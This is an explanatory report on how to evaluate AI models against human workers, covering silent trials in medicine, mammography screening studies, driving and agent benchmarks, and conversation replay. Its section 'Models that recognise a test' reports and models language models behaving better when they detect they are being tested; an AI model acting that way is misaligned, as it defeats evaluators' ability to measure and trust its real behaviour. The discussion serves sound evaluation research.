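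Contraction can test only models that are stricter than the most lenient judge. It also credits the model with the lenient judge's 10 detentions, which may have depended on something the model can't see. And it requires records of who made each decision. Guerdan and colleagues describe a more general statistical method that later researchers developed from contraction, but they could not use it for the healthcare programme because their records did not identify the doctors.

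### Randomising only the disagreements

All the uncertainty about the unused model comes from cases where it disagrees with the human, so an operator willing to run a live trial can randomize only those cases. The human and the model each make a choice for every new case. If the choices match, the operator uses that choice. If they differ, the operator flips a coin to pick one. This creates overlap on every disagreement, and hidden confounding cannot affect the comparison because the coin flip is independent of what the human knows.

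Leaving out the agreements also makes the trial more precise. In an ordinary trial, which assigns all 1,000 patients to the doctor or the model at random, most patients would get the same treatment either way, and chance differences between the two groups add noise. If the model is as good as the doctor on the disagreements, the standard error of the difference in overall recovery rates is about 2.1 points. Randomising only the 200 disagreements reduces it to 1.1 points, so the operator can reach the same precision with about a third as many patients.

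Knowing where the doctor and the model agree also makes the safety constraint from Wu and colleagues less restrictive. With a permitted loss of 5%, an operator who assumes that the model might score zero can give it only 50 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor would have chosen differently for only about 10 of them. But no recoveries can be lost where the two agree, because the patient gets the same treatment either way. The doctor's treatment works for 80% of the 200 patients on whom they disagree, so the operator could use the model's treatment on 55 of them and lose no more than the permitted 44 recoveries, even if it failed every time. That provides more than five times as much evidence about the disagreements for the same worst-case loss. The doctor still has to make a choice for every patient during the trial, so the operator saves no labour.

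With selective labels, even fewer cases need to be randomised. In Wisconsin, the outcomes of the 195 releases against the formula's advice are already known, so the court would need to randomise only among the 89 people whom the formula but not the judge would have released. It could release a random half of them to learn how they behave, but a judge had decided to set bail for these people. Where the law or the stakes rule that out, the court can still randomise whether the judge sees the recommendation, as Dane County did, though this gives a range instead of a single figure.

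## What have silent trials beside human workers found?

Settling disagreements between the human and the model by coin flip affects real people, and many operators can't accept that before they know more about the model. They can first run a silent trial, in which the model answers real cases as they arrive and the operator records its answers but withholds them from everyone who decides a case. This is passive monitoring under realistic conditions, since the model gets the same late, incomplete or oddly formatted inputs it would get in live use.

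Hospitals have run many such trials. A review cited in *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) counted 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *STEP* requires the model to be frozen, meaning that nobody changes it during the trial.

### How a silent trial works

*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a trial protocol for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. The model uses signals from bedside monitors to estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating. The trial would run for six months and could cover up to 1,200 patients.

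Software collects the signals, fills gaps, removes duplicates and passes the result to the model. In a test with 11 signals, half the messages got through within 4.6 seconds and nine in ten within about 64 seconds. The doctors treating the patients don't see the model's estimates. Only medical trainees do, and they have no direct responsibility for patients while they take part.

The hardest part is establishing which patients were deteriorating. Hospital records don't show this, so the developers trained the model on cardiac arrests instead. But if staff notice a decline and prevent the arrest, a correct warning from the model looks like a false alarm. The protocol therefore relies on the trainees' judgement. A trainee scans a code at the patient's bed and enters a risk estimate before the app shows the model's recent estimates. The trainee then corrects the model's latest estimate and can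 write down the reason.

People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Each trainee therefore gives one estimate before seeing the model's and another afterwards, and the difference shows how far they shift. However, Tonekaboni and colleagues plan to track the model's performance against the corrected estimate, which the model may have influenced. It would be safer to use the trainee's first estimate.

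A silent trial also needs a rule stating which results would justify live use. The protocol's main text lists many things to measure, including breakdowns and differences between age groups, but sets no score the model must reach. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends fixing the acceptance criteria in advance, naming the people responsible and preparing a way to switch back. It adds that success in a silent trial does not by itself justify live use.

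*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. El Arab and colleagues' own review covers medical AI after development. Only 18 of its 628 distinct records met the criteria, and few of those followed a system in live use.

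Silent trials can't answer some questions. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it can't directly show whether a model would save pathologists time or change their decisions, because the pathologists never see the model's output. But withholding the output makes it easier to get permission. The ethics board in Toronto waived patient consent, and *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British hospital trusts could approve a silent run of X-ray software as an evaluation of their own service.

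### Faults that live inputs reveal

Another trial in Toronto, in 2020, found a non-medical fault. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which ones had a blockage that would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from its development data, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

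The researchers first suspected that the cause was the patients, who were younger than those in the development data and had more blockages on the right side. Adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. The main cause turned out to be the file format, since the development images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Because they had used these cases to repair the model, they needed new ones to test it. A second silent trial, on 711 kidneys, gave an AUROC of 0.91.

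The clinicians had chosen a target of 90% for sensitivity, the share of blocked kidneys that the model detects. The broken model detected 100% of them because it labelled every kidney as blocked. It would have passed a promotion rule based only on sensitivity.

An accuracy score can also stay high while the model becomes unusable. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues report running a Google model silently at 12 London sites in 2023. The model scores each mammogram and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers had set this threshold using older data. In the first weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3% respectively. After the researchers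 changed the threshold, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

Throughout, the model ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the threshold no longer suited the mammograms of 2023, and an operator who watched only the AUROC would have missed this. The trial also showed that the screening programme's software could not accept the model's results automatically.

A silent trial can continue alongside live use. In spring 2025, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, gave one group of clinicians a language model that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. For the other clinicians, the model ran silently, so Penda could count the warnings they would have received. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) also reports that many clinicians had slow systems, and the model's feedback reached them too late to be of much use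 until Penda improved the tool. Earlier tests had not shown this problem.

### Three readers for every mammogram

In many countries, two radiologists already read each mammogram, so it is easy to add a model and compare all three on the same cases. The ScreenTrustCAD study did this for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*).

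Each radiologist read the mammogram without seeing the other's result or the model's. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to recall the woman. If further imaging still looked suspicious, a biopsy settled whether she had cancer. Since every mammogram had three independent readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

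| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the model | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The model alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the model | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

If the model had replaced the second radiologist, the first radiologist and the model together would have flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged. The net gain is 11 cancers, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from no change to a gain of 9%. The other 242 cancers would have been flagged either way, so they don't affect the difference. If the two pairs had instead screened separate groups of 55,581 women each and produced the same totals, the interval would have run from about a 12% loss to a 24% gain.

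The model alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. Radiologists would still have discussed every mammogram it flagged, but they would not have looked at the other 94%.

ScreenTrustCAD was not strictly silent, since the model's flags could lead to a recall and the radiologists could see its markings during the discussion. In a fully silent trial, nobody would have followed up the women with the 19 extra cancers, and the model's correct flags would have counted as false alarms until the cancers were found some other way.

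Even so, the trial may underestimate the model. The model alone flagged 1,898 of the mammograms, and the radiologists dismissed 1,811 of these after discussion. Dembrower and colleagues suspect the radiologists were more inclined to dismiss them because they knew that two human readers had seen nothing suspicious.

Under the trial's preset criterion, a new arrangement would pass if the results ruled out a loss of more than 15% of the cancers that two radiologists find. The researchers chose this margin because an earlier study had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. The margin is generous for a replacement, since an arrangement that missed 20 of the 250 cancers could still have passed. The actual results were well within this margin.

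### Cancers that surface later

Dembrower and colleagues could count the cancers that each combination found but not the ones it missed. After the readings and discussions, 53,865 women had no further tests, and some of them will have had cancer. Cancers that no reader flagged don't affect the differences in the table, because every combination missed them. But without the total number of cancers, nobody can calculate the share that any combination found.

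That share is lower than one might expect. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% in the German programme, even though two radiologists read every mammogram there too. Many of the remaining cancers are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening.

Kelly and colleagues also tested Google's model on stored mammograms from 115,973 British women whose health records covered the following 39 months. The model flagged 91.3% of the 876 cancers that the original screening had found. On the same mammograms, it flagged about a quarter of the 336 cancers that appeared before the next screening and about a quarter of the 789 found at that screening. Overall, the model flagged 54.1% of the 2,001 cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

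An evaluation that ended with the original screening would have counted about 280 of the model's flags as false alarms, even though the women flagged were later diagnosed with cancer. Some of these flags may have been correct by chance, since the model marked the exact location of the later cancer in only a little over half of the cases. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found a similar pattern in Norway. The 3% of mammograms that an AI system scored as most suspicious included 81.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 19.0% of the interval cancers.

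Researchers have to follow separate groups of women for years to learn whether a new way of reading mammograms leaves fewer cancers undetected. ScreenTrustCAD can't provide this comparison because every woman went through the same process with all three readers. The MASAI trial was designed with separate groups, randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022.

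The MASAI trial tested software in live use, supporting radiologists. According to Lund University, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist, and reading work fell by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Because a human still read every mammogram, the trial doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

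*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the preset limit of 20% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

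These rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively, appeared later. The AI group had roughly 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra detections. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

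The interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, three years after the last woman enrolled. Both Swedish trials tested software from around 2021, so their designs are now more useful than their performance results.

### The same hospital after the switch

The Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with the model in June 2023 (Karolinska Institutet, 2023). This was a year after the trial's last mammogram, so the planned 23-month follow-up for missed cancers could not have been complete.

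Dembrower has since presented results from live use that can be compared with the trial's. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* covers a December 2024 talk, and Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* covers a later one. The table shows the change from two radiologists to one radiologist and the model.

| | Trial | Live use, first talk | Live use, later talk |
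|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms flagged | +21% | +18% | not given |
| Women recalled | −4% | −11% | −26% |
| Cancers found | +4% | +1% or +15% | +12% |

The cancer figures in the first talk don't agree. The counts are 93 cancers among 16,217 women before the switch and 154 among 26,629 afterwards, or 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, but the stated detection rates are 4.8 and 5.5 per 1,000. Even if the counts are right, they are compatible with anything from a 22% fall to a 30% rise in the detection rate, so a before-and-after comparison of this size can't confirm or refute a 4% gain.

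The trial predicted the rise in flagged mammograms well but the fall in recalls poorly. Flags depend only on the model and one radiologist, whereas recalls also depend on how the radiologists in the discussion respond to those flags. The trial may therefore have measured the model's behaviour more reliably than its effect on the radiologists, though other changes at the hospital could also have affected the live figures.

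Other countries report larger gains in live use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with similar recall rates. The German radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so part of the difference may come from their choices.

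### General models on paid projects

Models that read mammograms do one narrow task, but general models can attempt much of the work that people do on a computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measuring how often reviewers judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. This is a paired comparison, although the projects are already finished, so no client is waiting for the agent's work.

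In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. An operator who tested the best agent in October 2025 and decided to keep its freelancers would have been right about that agent, but the result would have been badly out of date 13 months later. The result also depends on which model the operator tests. Anthropic's table gives scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

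Reviewers judged Claude Fable 5.2's result to be worse than the professional's on 58.7% of the projects, so the score doesn't mean that the model could take over all of this work. An operator would want to defer those projects to professionals if it could identify them in advance.

Keeping such a test up to date costs money, because each comparison requires a professional to do the work and someone competent to grade both versions. Suppose an operator compares 300 projects, each of which takes a professional ten hours and a grader one hour. The first test takes 3,000 hours of professional work and 300 hours of grading. To test a new model, the operator can reuse the professional work and pay only for another 300 hours of grading, if that model wasn't trained on the projects. In a silent trial, the operator's staff are already doing the 3,000 hours of work for customers, so the comparison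 adds only the grading.

Developers of general models can reuse old inputs on a much larger scale. They have records of what people asked earlier models, and they can give the same requests to an unreleased model without showing users its replies, as OpenAI does in its production evaluations. Nobody has to do the task again, but a person or another model still has to grade the replies.

Replaying an old conversation with a new model is realistic for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responds to what the earlier model wrote. A developer can test the new model's next reply at any point in the conversation, but can't see where a whole conversation with it would have led. After release, the developer can check its forecast of how often a behaviour would occur by counting that behaviour in live conversations.

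### Failures too rare to appear

A trial may be long enough to compare average quality but much too short to detect a rare, serious failure. Suppose the model fails on each case with probability $p$, independently of the other cases. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

This probability is 5% when $np = \log 20$, or about 3. An operator that sees no failures in $n$ cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

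In ScreenTrustCAD, for example, the model returned a result for all 55,581 women, but its true rate of failing to return one could still be as high as 1 in 18,500. In the intensive care protocol, which covers at most 1,200 patients, a kind of failure that never appeared could still affect 1 patient in 400. If an operator sees no failures in 3,000 silent cases and then gives the model a million live ones, the operator can't rule out 1,000 failures among the live cases.

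Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs in $n$ cases, the upper limit on the rate rises to about $4.7/n$, and the operator needs around 470,000 cases. Running the human alongside the model doesn't reduce these numbers much, because the human's record on the same cases provides little information about failures that only the model makes.

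The formula also assumes that the operator notices every failure. If the operator's checks catch only a share $s$ of failures, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$, so checks that miss half of all failures double the limit. Replaying stored requests can easily supply hundreds of thousands of cases, but the operator still needs a reliable way to recognise failures among them.

Failures that share a cause are harder to rule out. The kidney model stopped working when the image format changed, and testing it on thousands more JPEGs would not have revealed the problem. For these failures, $n$ is the number of different hospitals, scanners or file formats in the trial, which is usually small. For small $n$, the exact limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. If a model works at all of 12 randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 22% of hospitals like them.

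## When does using a model change how well it does?

Before relying on a silent trial, the operator has to consider whether the model would have scored the same if people had used its output. In some tasks, acting on the model's early answers changes the situations it has to handle later. In others, people change what they do because of the model. Some language models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

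### Tasks with many steps

A model's reading of one mammogram doesn't change the next one, but when a car is being driven, each movement of the wheel changes what the camera sees next. If a model runs silently while a human drives, it can propose steering angles, but the human steers, so the model never encounters the situations its own mistakes would cause. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the model's actions move the car.

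A simple calculation shows what the silent trial leaves out. Suppose the model makes a mistake on a share $\varepsilon$ of steps while the car is on course, and each mistake takes the car off course. Once off course, the model recovers with probability $q$ on each step. In a long run of live use, the share of steps it spends off course is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + q}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the share of steps spent off course is 2% for a model that recovers half the time and 17% for one that recovers one time in twenty. A model that never recovers spends an average of 37 of its first 100 steps off course. In a silent trial where the human stays on course, all three make one mistake per hundred steps, so the trial measures $\varepsilon$ but provides no evidence about $q$.

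Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to drive in a simulator. They compared each model's steering error on recorded expert driving with the share of trips it completed. Two models had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second model made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error. Among the better half of the models, the absolute correlation between squared steering error and trips completed was only 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when they also tested the models on images from cameras pointing left and right, which resemble what a car sees when it has turned off course.

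More recent models still do much worse when they drive than when they only plan. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Starting from recorded positions, four of the models planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. When the same models drove in simulators, they completed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Between 88% and 100% of the recorded human drives passed.

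For one of these models, the researchers measured the same error both ways. Its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames when it started from the human's positions inside a junction, and in 12% when it drove on from its own positions.

Gao and colleagues also intervened to find the cause. Rotating the car by four degrees as it entered a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while moving it sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. They then took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan for the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees. The models then passed 36 of the turns, compared with three when corrections of the same size were made in a random direction. Small heading errors therefore cause many of the failures, and a human driver corrects such errors before a silent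 model has to.

How well a test on recordings predicts driving also depends on how the operator scores it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compiled published results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Among seven models, the one whose planned positions were closest to the recorded ones had the second-lowest driving score. A score that also includes collisions, road edges and progress ranked eight models in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.90. The main exception was a very cautious model that came third on recordings and fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly.

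The models in that comparison differ in design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that when Waymo's researchers scaled up a single family of models, performance on recordings was a good proxy for the number of closed-loop failures. An operator who has seen one version of a model in live use can therefore learn more from a silent test of the next version than an operator who is testing an unfamiliar model. But even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to replace the human.

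### Software agents and conversations

An agent that operates a phone or a website faces the same problem, because each click determines the next screen. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derive a lower limit on the probability $J$ that such an agent completes a task of $H$ steps:

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

Here $M$ is the probability, on recorded screens, that the agent takes the same action as the human, and $\eta$ is the probability that it takes a different action that is also valid. $C$ is the largest ratio, over all screens, of how often the agent reaches a screen to how often that screen appears in the records.

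Suppose 99% of the agent's actions on recorded screens are valid and a task has 15 steps. If the agent reaches the same screens as the human equally often ($C = 1$), it completes at least 85% of tasks. With $C = 3$, this lower bound falls to 55%. For a 40-step task with the same $C$, it falls below zero and so guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the records. A test on recordings can estimate $M$, but a person has to judge the unrecorded actions to find $\eta$, and measuring $C$ requires live use or a simulation.

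Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy of many versions of their agents, saved during training, on recorded steps with their success on complete phone tasks. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 for versions trained to stay close to a model that had learned from human demonstrations, and 0.63 for the rest. This fits the formula, since an agent that acts like the human mostly reaches screens that the human also reached.

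Scores on recordings can also be too low. The agents in *UItron* (2025) consistently completed more tasks in live environments than on recordings. A test on recordings counts the whole task as a failure after one wrong step, but an agent in a live environment can notice the mistake and go back.

In a conversation, a silent model reads the human's earlier replies instead of its own. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect in long Chinese conversations, using GPT-5.5, a strong language model, as the careful author of the earlier replies. One kind of task was to track prices, dates and rules that the user kept revising. On this task, 17 models scored an average of 75.4 out of 100 when they continued a conversation that GPT-5.5 had conducted, but 61.3 when they had written all the earlier replies themselves. They scored 75.1 when the earlier replies were removed, so their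 own replies had lowered their scores.

In another kind of task, the predecessor's replies helped. The user might mention having a cat early on and much later ask for flowers, some of which are poisonous to cats. The models scored 53.4 after GPT-5.5's replies, which tended to restate such facts as requirements, and 44.3 after their own. A silent model that reads a careful human agent's transcripts would get similar help, but would lose it when it took over from the human.

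The gap varied even among strong models. On the tasks with revised information, it was less than half a point for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but about 10 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure comes from a single run. An operator therefore has to measure the gap for the model it plans to use instead of applying a standard correction.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found the same effect in smaller or older models. Users revealed 48 mathematics problems one piece at a time. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 when given only the user's messages, but 33 when also given its own earlier replies. Mistral-7B solved 17 without its earlier replies and 3 with them.

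Two changes reduce the damage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, but this suits only tasks that don't depend on earlier information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that past errors stop causing new ones if a model reasons at length before each answer. The damage also matters less to an operator who only wants to choose between models, because *TurnWise* (2026) found that weaker earlier replies changed the models' scores but usually not their ranking.

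### When the human takes over too late

Many operators plan to limit the risk of live use by returning a case to the human if the model does badly. Conservative exploration, a method of limiting losses during live trials, relies on the same fallback and assumes that the human, who serves as the baseline, always performs at the usual level. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) shows that this assumption fails in tasks with many steps, because a step that looks safe by itself can lead to a state from which even the baseline recovers poorly.

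Suppose a support agent normally earns 0.9 on each of the ten steps of a conversation. The model handles step 3 and promises a refund the company doesn't allow. The human takes over, but the customer is now angry, and the human earns only 0.4 on each of the remaining seven steps. Counting only step 3 gives a loss of at most 0.9, but the actual loss is $0.9 + 7 \times 0.5 = 4.4$.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare the expected reward of all actions so far, including their effects on later states, with what the baseline would have earned if it had been used from the start. Their algorithm estimates how each action changes the state and tries a new policy only if a pessimistic forecast satisfies this constraint. It can also learn these effects while the baseline is in use, but only for actions the baseline takes.

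For tasks that end and restart, such as separate conversations, the constraint takes the same form as in the one-step problem, except that the operator scores the model on whole conversations, each counted as one case. For tasks that never restart, the analysis assumes that any policy eventually gets from any state to any other. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover permanent damage, such as a fatal crash, because earlier states can no longer be reached.

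### Models that advise people

A hospital may use a model to advise a doctor instead of replacing one. The doctor's final decision then affects the patient, and a silent trial of the model can't show what that decision would be.

Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. Both are right about 800, only the doctor is right about 50, only the model is right about 100, and both are wrong about 50. The doctor is therefore right 85% of the time and the model 90%. Now the hospital shows the doctor the model's answers, and the doctor always picks one of the two. A doctor who could always tell which was right would score 95%. One who always followed the model would score 90% and, through over-reliance, misdiagnose the 50 patients whom only the doctor had diagnosed correctly. One who gave way to the model only when it was wrong would score 80%, less than without any advice.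 The silent trial narrows the result to between 80% and 95%, and where it falls in that range depends on when the doctor follows the model.

A less accurate model may help the doctor more. Suppose another model is right about only 870 of the patients, but these include 140 of the 150 whom the doctor alone gets wrong. A doctor who could recognise the model's mistakes would be right about 99% of patients, although a doctor who always followed it would do worse than with the first model.

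Doctors can recognise some mistakes because they have information that the model lacks, such as a family history that nobody typed in. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* analyses how hard it is to find the best way to advise such a person. In the paper's setup, the machine makes a recommendation, the human combines it with private information and acts, and both observe the reward. The machine does not observe what the human would have done after a different recommendation.

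Suppose there are $N$ ways of advising, two possible actions and a human who responds to advice in a fixed way. If the machine has all the human's information, including how the human responds, it can keep regret over $T$ cases to at most $\sqrt{4T\log N}$. With 1,000 ways of advising and a million cases, that is about 5,300. If the human has private information or responds in ways the machine can't predict, the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{TN}$, or about 32,000 before a constant factor.

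The logarithm disappears because the operator has to try each way of advising to learn how well it works. An operator can score 1,000 models on the same case without showing the doctor their output, but can show the doctor only one recommendation and see one response. When a model gives advice, the operator therefore gets bandit feedback about the doctor and model together, instead of full information about the model. The paper identifies conditions under which learning is efficient again, for example when the human and the machine can each learn to act well independently. According to the paper, medical applications often rely on this condition without stating it.

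An operator can directly measure how people respond to the model's advice by randomising whether they see it, as the court in Dane County did. If doctors learn from the model and treat later patients differently, the hospital should randomise doctors instead of patients. This reduces the effective sample size, since 1,000 patients of 20 doctors may provide little more evidence about doctors' responses than 20 observations.

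### People who adapt to the model

Spammers write messages to get past the filter in use, so they have no reason to evade a new filter while it runs silently. Suppose the new filter catches 95% of spam in a silent trial. After the switch, spammers rewrite half of their messages. The unchanged filter catches only 40% of those and still 95% of the rest, or 67.5% overall. Job applicants can adapt similarly once they learn which phrases a screening model scores highly, and traders can compete away the profit from a successful forecast.

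Researchers use the term performative prediction for settings in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes that it predicts. Write $D(\text{human})$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes while the human decides, and $D(m)$ for the distribution after model $m$ takes over. With $r_m$ as the model's reward on a case, the silent trial estimates the left side of this comparison, while the operator wants the right side:

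$$\mathbb{E}_{D(\text{human})}[r_m] \quad\text{against}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D(m)}[r_m].$$

More silent cases make the estimate of the left side more precise, but do not bring it closer to the right side.

Publishing a travel-time forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a drive takes 40 minutes and a model correctly forecasts this without publishing it. When a traffic service publishes the forecast, some drivers choose another road and the drive takes 25 minutes. Suppose more generally that publishing a forecast of $f$ minutes makes the drive take $45 - f/2$ minutes. If the service keeps updating its forecast to the latest drive time, the forecasts go from 40 to 25, 32.5 and 28.75, and eventually settle at 30, where the drive takes as long as forecast. If drivers respond twice as strongly, so that the drive takes $60 - f$ minutes, the forecasts keep alternating between 40 and 20.

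Repeatedly updating a model can restore its accuracy when people respond only weakly to its forecasts, but an accurate forecast does not always lead to a good decision. A bank that charges high interest to people it expects to default may cause some of those defaults. Its forecast then looks correct, even though more people might have repaid at a lower rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Applicants and spammers react to a model in live use, but a language model may itself behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote during tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. This suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour, though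 the score isn't misleading if the model would have behaved the same way anyway.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 of the cases it classifies as tests and 1 in 100 of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, it misbehaves in 0.28% of test cases and 1% of live ones. An operator relying on the tests would underestimate the live rate by a factor of more than three, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct this.

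A model is less likely to recognise a silent trial as a test than an invented scenario, because the trial's inputs come from real cases. If the model only has to write one reply, the input need not show that the operator will withhold it. Actions are harder to withhold, because when an agent in a silent trial tries to send a payment or an email, the operator has to block the action and supply a made-up result, which may reveal the test. The operator can read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

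### How far simulation can replace live use

A simulation lets the model's actions affect what happens next. Its value depends on how closely it reproduces what the model sees and how other people react. Some driving simulations reproduce only what the model sees. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model sees new images as its car moves, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so they will not brake or swerve if the model cuts them off.

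Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, offer a compromise that tests recovery without a full simulation and so takes less computation. For each recorded scene, they prepare images in advance from positions that the car might reach four seconds later. The model plans first from the recorded position and then from the prepared ones. The prepared positions closest to where the first plan would have taken the car count most toward the score. Across 83 driving programs, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best test that used only recorded starting positions.

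That improvement is useful, but the closed-loop scores also came from a simulator. Four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested got similar scores, between 88.6 and 91.7, on a public benchmark that uses the method, and those scores did not show how often the models failed turns. Each prepared view is near the human driver's path, so the model still never sees the result of several of its own plans in a row.

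Full simulators let errors accumulate, but their results can differ. One model completed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. The developers of five models had used one of the simulators to train them or report results. These models completed an average of 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the others. Some of this difference may arise because each simulator has its own turns, but an operator should still be wary of a result from the simulator that a model's developer used.

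New locations add another source of error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared six driving models' benchmark ranks with their behaviour near pedestrians at a new site and found correlations no larger than 0.43. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

Simulation can also help repair a model. Gao and colleagues trained part of a lane-keeping model on recorded drives, which raised its success on turns from 19% to 51%. They then let it drive in the simulator and trained it further on the correct actions for the situations it reached, raising its success to 76%. Its success also rose in two simulators they had not used for training, from 11% to 56% in one and from 3% to 47% in the other.

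Software tasks are easier to simulate because an operator can often copy the whole environment. A coding agent can complete a whole task on a copy of a company's program, and the operator can score the result without putting it into use. The copy is less faithful when the task involves live websites or other people. An operator can have another language model play a customer, but the score then depends on how well that model imitates customers.

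### Replay and small live trials

For many language tasks, the most practical substitute for using the model is to replay real conversations. OpenAI has reported that models recognise replayed user conversations as tests less often than they recognise artificial scenarios. To test more than one reply at a time and learn how the model performs when it has to continue from its own earlier replies, an operator can have it write those replies again, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. This works if the user's messages would have been much the same whatever the model wrote, but not if the user was reacting to a mistake that the new model would not make.

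A small randomised live trial captures the effects that replay and simulation miss. The operator randomly assigns whole journeys or conversations to the model or the human, so early mistakes affect later steps. People respond to output that has real consequences, and there is no test for the model to detect. The trial exposes the people in it to a risk that the operator can limit but not remove.

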